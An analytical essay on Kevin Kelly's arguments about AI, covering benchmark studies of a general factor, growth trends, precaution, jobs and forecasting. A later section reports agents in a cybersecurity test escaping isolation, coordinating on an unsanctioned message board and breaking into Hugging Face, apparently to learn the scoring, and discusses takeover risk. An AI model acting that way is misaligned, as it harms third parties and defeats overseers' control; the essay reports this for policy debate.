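If Kelly is right that intelligence is not a single dimension, a model's score on one kind of test should predict fairly little about its scores on others. Researchers check this with factor analysis, a method psychologists developed to find a few hidden quantities that would explain why people's test scores rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one general factor accounts for 90% of the variation in 19 AI models' scores on five benchmarks, compared with typically 40–60% in people.

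Larger samples give lower shares, but these are still above the human range. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79% across twelve benchmarks for 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different settings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, which found about 66%.

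Researchers disagree more about whether one factor is enough. Kearns also describes the first study of this kind, in which Burnell and colleagues found three factors. The largest explained only 33% of the variation the tests shared. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70%, but up to three pass the statistical test for keeping them. Zhu's test retained only one, but three factors predicted a model's score on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than a plain average did.

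Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, simply assumed that one number describes each model, then checked how well it predicted the scores. They gave each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this formula to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. Some errors followed a pattern. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at coding and worse on a test involving images, and Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

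Part of the general factor reflects when models were released. Newer models have had more computing power and better training, so they beat older ones at almost everything, just as ten-year-olds beat five-year-olds at both arithmetic and the high jump. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample is too small to be confident about the size of the drop.

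Specialised systems are also nearly absent. Zhu required scores on at least eight of thirteen benchmarks, so AlphaFold could not have qualified. *Frontier Lag* (2026) raises the same problem with Epoch AI's index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method, and quotes Epoch AI's warning that narrow models may score low despite being very capable in their fields. Kelly expects such narrow systems to be the most common kind of AI.

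Even so, the results count against the Swiss army knife argument. If getting better at coding made models worse at science, the two scores would have a negative correlation. Zhu found a positive correlation between every pair of benchmarks, averaging 0.79. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports the closest thing to an exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge. Growing budgets could be hiding trade-offs among models of the same age. The contrast between Claude and Gemini looks like one, but the effect is small compared with the large general improvement.

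These studies compare AI models only with one another. A task that is easy for people can be hard for every model, and vice versa. METR's latest capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet AI has also settled mathematical problems that defeated experts for decades. With this mix of strengths and weaknesses, today's AI resembles Machine B. The general factor suggests how it could become Machine A, because all its scores tend to rise together.

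### What is growing exponentially?

Kelly also wrote in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" that intelligence was increasing exponentially by any measure. He said that only the inputs, such as processors and storage, were growing exponentially, and that AIs were not becoming twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that exponential improvements in computing and algorithms add levels of ability one at a time.

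"Twice as smart" makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. Twenty kilograms is twice as heavy as ten, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. METR's measure of task length has a true zero because it counts hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the best model at the start of the year succeeded about half the time at software tasks that would take a human engineer about five hours. Its successor, two and a half months later, managed about twelve hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. From 2019 through 2025, the task length doubled a little less than twice a year. Doubling every seven months would make it about 35 times as long in three years.

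METR's November update added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks overstate what the models can do. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times those of the tasks AI completes in real use inside OpenAI, and 41 times those at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating the chart would predict.

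On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gained a steady 0.55 points or so a year, and scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, much as Kurzweil had told Kelly. But Ho and colleagues also found that each extra 0.55 points goes with tasks about 7.6 times as long. Progress is linear in points but exponential in hours because the points work like a logarithm. On any given benchmark, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success by a fixed amount.

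A third measure is pretraining loss, or how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by only about 0.022 a year. This slow decline fits Kelly's account best, since spending on AI grew enormously over the same period. Since February 2026, loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

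However, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. That stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

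The measures also differ on when progress sped up. In 2026 the loss data broke from their earlier trend, while two indices of capability did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers suggest a reason for the gap: models may differ in how well they use additional output. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an earlier acceleration in three of four measures, around the time that models began to reason at length before answering. The fourth measure gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

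If intelligence were a single quantity, good measures of it ought to speed up together, so these disagreements give Kelly's first claim some support. His claim that no measure showed exponential growth has held up less well, because task length has grown exponentially for most of the time since he wrote.

### From "meaningless" to "we don't know"

Kelly's position has moved twice. In 2008 he saw nothing to prevent machines from becoming smarter than people. In 2017 he called the idea meaningless, though he allowed at the end that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence. In *Without a theory of intelligence* (The Technium, August 2026), he asks whether intelligence has one dimension or many and answers, "We don't know that either."

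With this, Kelly gives up the first claim, because he can't call a comparison meaningless while he doesn't know whether there is a scale for it. In the same essay he likens AI developers to the builders of early steam engines, who had no theory of heat. He hopes that a theory of intelligence would show whether today's language models achieve 1% or 90% of what is physically possible on their chips. Such a percentage assumes that intelligence is a measurable quantity. The theory of heat is an odd model for someone who believes intelligence has many dimensions, since it showed that the maximum efficiency of any heat engine, whatever its design, depends only on the temperatures it works between.

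Two of Kelly's posts from autumn 2026 move further from the 2017 essay. In *Slop Style* he admires music videos that AI agents make from scientific papers. The work takes five kinds of expertise, from the science to choreography, and he calls it "a job for a superhuman". He may not mean the word strictly, but in 2017 he expected a mind that did many things to do none of them very well. In *Most Improbable Agent of You* he writes that the computing needed for a given capability has halved roughly every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. At either rate, the same amount of computing produces more capability every year, so growth in the inputs no longer accounts for all of the progress. Kelly concludes that people will soon be able to own and train AIs as varied as themselves, which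 fits his older view.

Felten expected machines to overtake people gradually, in more and more dimensions. Researchers could check this by drawing up a fixed list now of tasks at which people still beat the best models. The list might include designing a useful evaluation and judging a philosophical argument. If each new general-purpose model beats people at more of these tasks without getting worse at others, models are approaching Machine A. If judgement improves only when other skills get worse, or only in separate specialised systems, Kelly's trade-offs are real. To test Russell's argument, researchers would need a shorter list of the abilities that let one side get its way against another, such as planning, persuasion and acquiring resources, because an average over dozens of benchmarks could easily hide a change in them.

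## How much should be done now about the risk from AI?

Kelly has never put the chance of a runaway superhuman AI at zero. His view on how much people should do about it comes from a general theory of technology that he developed long before chatbots.

### What people can choose

Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, argues that the broad course of technology is inevitable but its form is open to choice. He thinks physics and the way large systems organise themselves push every society through similar stages, with metalworking before electricity and electricity before global communication. As evidence, he points out that several people usually arrive at the same invention independently. Earlier decisions then narrow later ones, as when a country builds its suburbs around the car. People still decide a good deal within those limits. He says the telephone was inevitable, but the iPhone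 was not. Likewise, nobody can prevent genetically engineered crops, but people can decide who owns and regulates them.

Kelly found a similar theory in the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23. Overcoming Bias' *What Tech Wants* quotes Kelly's dismay that a murderer had written one of the most astute analyses of the subject. In The Technium's *The Unabomber Was Right*, Kelly accepts the manifesto's description of technology, which closely matches his own idea of the technium, and agrees that inventions that are optional at first often become hard to avoid. He rejects Kaczynski's main claim, that technology reduces freedom. He says billions of people have left villages for cities, knowing what they were giving up, because cities offered them more choices. He adds that destroying industrial civilisation would kill billions.

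Kelly also quotes a passage in which people hand more and more decisions to machines, because the machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". He finds this "hard to argue against". This loss of control would require neither a single superhuman mind nor a fast takeoff, so his arguments against those don't rule it out. His reply is that technology gives each person more options than it removes. That could be true even as people collectively lose the power to change course. For example, someone who moves to a city has more jobs to choose from, but no say in whether the city depends on its power grid.

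### Precaution or testing in use

The mild form of the precautionary principle, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Kelly mainly attacks a stricter form, which prohibits anything that might cause significant harm until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk.

Kelly objects that almost everything harms someone, so the strict rule would forbid almost everything. He adds that the rule ignores the harm of going without a technology and the risks of whatever people use instead. His best argument is that tests can't reveal harms that appear only when a technology is widely used. Early critics of the car worried about exploding engines and failing brakes. Traffic jams, smog and long commutes appeared only once there were hundreds of thousands of cars, and no trial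 of a single car could have revealed them.

Kelly therefore wants people to try new technologies early and keep testing them for as long as they are in use. He adapts five rules from the philosopher Max More:

- imagine both the good and the bad results beforehand;
- keep measuring the actual ones;
- rank risks, including natural ones, and put proven harms before hypothetical ones;
- repair harm quickly and compensate the victims;
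- find a better use for a bad technology instead of banning it.

He admires the Amish, who often let a few members try a device, watch what it does to the community, and sometimes withdraw it.

His main example is the insecticide DDT. He says that spraying it inside houses cut malaria by 70% in the 1950s, but that farmers also spread it by the ton on cotton, and the bans that followed stopped both uses. He would have kept it for houses. Governments had adopted much the same solution. The treaty that he says phased out DDT altogether, evidently the Stockholm Convention of 2001, still allows countries to use it against insects that spread disease.

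Freon, which Kelly lists among the inventions that went wrong, is a counterexample to his claim that bans fail. In 1987 governments agreed to limit Freon and similar chemicals, before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. They later tightened the limits into a ban, and production has almost ended. It helped that substitutes were available and that only a few companies made the chemicals.

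Kelly recognises that technologies able to copy themselves are harder to test in use, because small effects grow quickly and the copies are hard to recall. He also asks what control people would have over an intelligence explosion. He still favours engaging with these technologies early, in what he calls a "try-atorium" instead of a moratorium. But the rule about repairing harm quickly is of little use if nobody can recall the technology causing it.

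### Protopia and the bet with Sale

Kelly coined the word protopia in 2011 for a future that gets slightly better each year and never becomes perfect, and he set the idea out in full in a July 2026 post. He puts the improvement at 1% or 2% a year, too little to notice except in retrospect. At 1%, the world would be twice as good after 70 years. Every invention also creates problems, and he expects AI to create the greatest that people have ever had. He is optimistic because he thinks we are better at solving problems than we suppose. He adds that protopia works only if no catastrophe interrupts the compounding, so the world needs institutions that guard against asteroids, nuclear war and other disasters, though he does not name AI as one of those disasters.

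In 1995 Kelly backed this outlook with a $1,000 bet that civilisation would not be close to collapse in 2020. His opponent was the writer Kirkpatrick Sale, who was known for smashing computers with a sledgehammer. Sale had predicted a combination of worthless currencies, war between rich and poor, and environmental catastrophe. Kelly (2021), in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, published the ruling by William Patrick, who had edited books by both men. Patrick gave the economy to Kelly and the environment to Sale, and called war a toss-up with an edge to Sale. Sale needed all three, so Kelly won, but Patrick called it "a squeaker". Sale refused to concede, and Kelly called him a cad in Steven Levy's report for Wired, quoted in Rad Geek People's Daily's *He Can Only Be Classified As A Cad* (2021). Sale did not accept Kelly's offer of double or nothing for 2045.

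The result is evidence against Sale's confident forecast, but it is little evidence about smaller risks. Even if collapse had had a one-in-ten chance, Kelly would probably have won. Such a bet is also a poor way to test pessimists, because money would be of little use to them after a collapse. Sale had also suggested that the ozone hole might make Australia unliveable, which didn't happen partly because governments banned the chemicals responsible.

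### From asteroids to swarms

In his 2017 essay on The Technium, Kelly compared superhuman AI to an asteroid strike. He thought both were possible, so he supported the B612 Foundation, which works on asteroid defence, and agreed with OpenAI's aim of building friendly AI with values that match ours. But he said such an unlikely event should not guide AI policy, just as the risk of an asteroid strike does not guide climate policy or city planning.

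Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids using craters and telescopes. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million, and from AI at one in ten. His figure for AI is a personal judgement, but even if it is a thousand times too high, the risk is still a hundred times greater than from asteroids. Kelly's comparison is also flawed regardless of these numbers, because AI policy affects the risk from AI, while city planning has no effect on asteroids. A closer comparison would be with a company that steered asteroids towards Earth to mine them. Even a small risk of a strike ought to guide the rules for that company.

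Kelly was blunter in The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025). He wrote it as a memo in November 2024 and republished it the following August because he thought it still held up. He says "doomers" believe the hype about AI and want rules for harms they can imagine instead of real ones. As far as he could determine, several hundred people, out of billions, had lost their jobs to AI. He calls the real harms "almost nil" and concludes that "we have time". He also proposes regulating each kind of AI separately, as governments do with aeroplanes, toasters, X-rays and rockets.

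The proposal to treat AIs like other machines allows more precaution than the rest of the memo does. Regulators certify an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers, and they license rockets before launch. Treating AIs the same way would therefore mean requiring advance approval for the most dangerous kinds.

By October 2026, Kelly was himself listing dangers from AI. In *Swarm Intelligence* he imagines AI in fifty years as a vast society of interacting minds, most of them built for dull, specialised tasks. People would hardly notice this society, but it could collapse suddenly, and it would breed parasites, scams and hostile agents. If harm came from many AIs interacting, there might be no single owner to blame, and nobody yet has a practical way to trace responsibility. Kelly would manage the swarm as a gardener does plants, with "many layers of fences, permissions, borders,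 and isolation" and constant intervention. None of this harm has happened on the scale he describes, yet he is already planning defences, including new kinds of insurance and an immune system to detect bad agents.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Trial and correction works only if people survive their mistakes. AI-risk writers argue that an AI able to overpower humanity would leave nobody able to correct it, so the safeguards must work the first time. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), add that tests on weaker systems cannot show whether the safeguards will work, because an AI that cannot take over is in a different situation from one that can. If they are right, the lack of catastrophic harm so far is little evidence of safety, since we would see it whether or not the danger was real.

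People who hold this view can agree with Kelly about the present. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as their developers intend. In September 2026 he judged current models low-risk but put the risk of human extinction above 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. This is also a personal estimate, but how much weight the risk deserves depends heavily on its probability. Ten per cent over a decade is about 1% a year. On a simple average, a 1% yearly chance of losing everything cancels a 1% yearly gain, so protopia would make no progress. If the yearly chance were one in a million, Kelly would be right to give the risk little weight.

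In *Why I Don't Worry About a Super AI*, Kelly replies that people will reprogram AIs that perform badly, and that AIs reprogramming themselves is the least likely of many scenarios. This assumes that people notice the problem in time and that the AI doesn't stop them from fixing it.

Kelly also says that he would much rather have a billion AIs running the world than three or four. That would spread power, but it would make safeguards harder to maintain. He hopes people will own AIs that they can train without anyone's permission or guidelines. If a billion people each owned such an AI, and one in a million of them wanted to commit mass murder, a thousand would-be murderers would have an AI they could train to help them.

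Large numbers of AIs can also act together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

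The isolation Kelly relies on had failed, though he could say that people discovered the break-in and could learn from it, as his method requires. A single company ran all the agents, so California knew whom to sue, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI...* (November 2026). If the agents had belonged to dozens of companies, the state would have faced the problem of assigning blame that Kelly describes.

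### Jobs

In *Better Than Human*, Kelly (2012) predicted that automation would replace 70% of today's occupations, including white-collar ones, before the end of the century. He expected new occupations to take their place, as happened when farm work shrank. Workers would at first deny that a robot could do their job, then eventually find a new job that is "much more fun and pays more".

Replacing 70% of occupations in 88 years at a steady rate means replacing about 1.4% of the remaining ones each year. Doing it in ten years would mean about 11% a year. The decline of farming took two centuries, so it is poor evidence of how people would cope with the faster pace.

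Kelly's count of several hundred lost jobs leaves out people whom employers never hired. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring, not layoffs.

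They name AI only as a possible cause. The fall began five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies had reorganised their work around AI, and higher interest rates or over-hiring during the pandemic could explain much of it. A better test would look within the same companies and compare hiring for jobs that AI can do with hiring for jobs it cannot. Still, if AI caused even a tenth of the gap, it would account for 150,000 jobs, which is hundreds of times Kelly's figure, though he did say that the figure would rise.

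Kelly named help-desk operators among the first people to lose jobs to AI. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. But the Philippine industry association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, which is far from the happy ending Kelly described in 2012.

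### Adoption

Kelly says "we have time" partly because he expects companies to adopt AI slowly. He says companies must redesign their work around AI, as they once did around electric motors and telephones, and that this would take 5 to 10 years even if AI stopped improving.

Sales have grown faster than that might suggest. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), counts $100 billion in combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July. Forecasters with strong track records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. But there is no sign yet of a similar jump in productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* (November 2026), reports a yearly rise in output per hour at the low end of the range for the past two years. Many things affect productivity, but this is roughly what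 one would expect if Kelly is right that companies can buy AI much faster than they can reorganise around it.

Slow adoption gives workers and schools time to adjust. It offers much less protection against a dangerous model, which could do harm before any customer has used it. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while taking a test.

### Kelly's record as a forecaster

In a 2014 Wired essay, quoted in *The business plans of the next 10,000 startups are easy to forecast* (2014), Kelly predicted that people would "cognitize" everything they had once electrified. He later called this "cognifying". The essay also predicted that AI would replace search as Google's main product by 2024. Quotewise's *By 2026, Google's main product will not be search but AI* gives a later date.

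| Forecast | Due | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups will "take X and add AI" (2014) | Soon | Right |
| AI will replace search as Google's main product | 2024, then 2026 | Wrong for 2024, unclear for 2026 |
| Automation will replace 70% of occupations (2012) | 2100 | Open |
| An individual will be able to afford to train a model like today's best (2026) | About 2036 | Open |

In 2024, search advertising still brought in more than half the revenue of Google's parent company. The version of Kelly's prediction for 2026 is hard to judge because Google now puts AI-written answers in its search results. He also presented Baxter, a cheap factory robot, as the forerunner of personal robots, but its maker closed in 2018.

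These are only a few forecasts, but in them Kelly predicted the direction of AI better than its timing. That matters for his advice, because "we have time" is a forecast about timing.

### Evidence short of a catastrophe

Failures short of a disaster can show whether trial and correction is keeping up with stronger AI models. Developers could report every case in which agents get past their restrictions, and outside evaluators could check whether each repair still works on the next, stronger model. If the repairs keep working and serious escapes become rarer, Kelly's method is working. The case for setting limits in advance becomes much stronger if agents built on each new model escape in new ways, or if people discover the escapes only months later.

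Governments could decide how to respond to test results before they know them. For example, they could require a company whose model escapes its test environment to stop developing it until an outside evaluator approves the fix. This rule would apply after a measured failure, as Kelly wants, but before the harm was irreversible. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that humanity might not survive the first serious escape.
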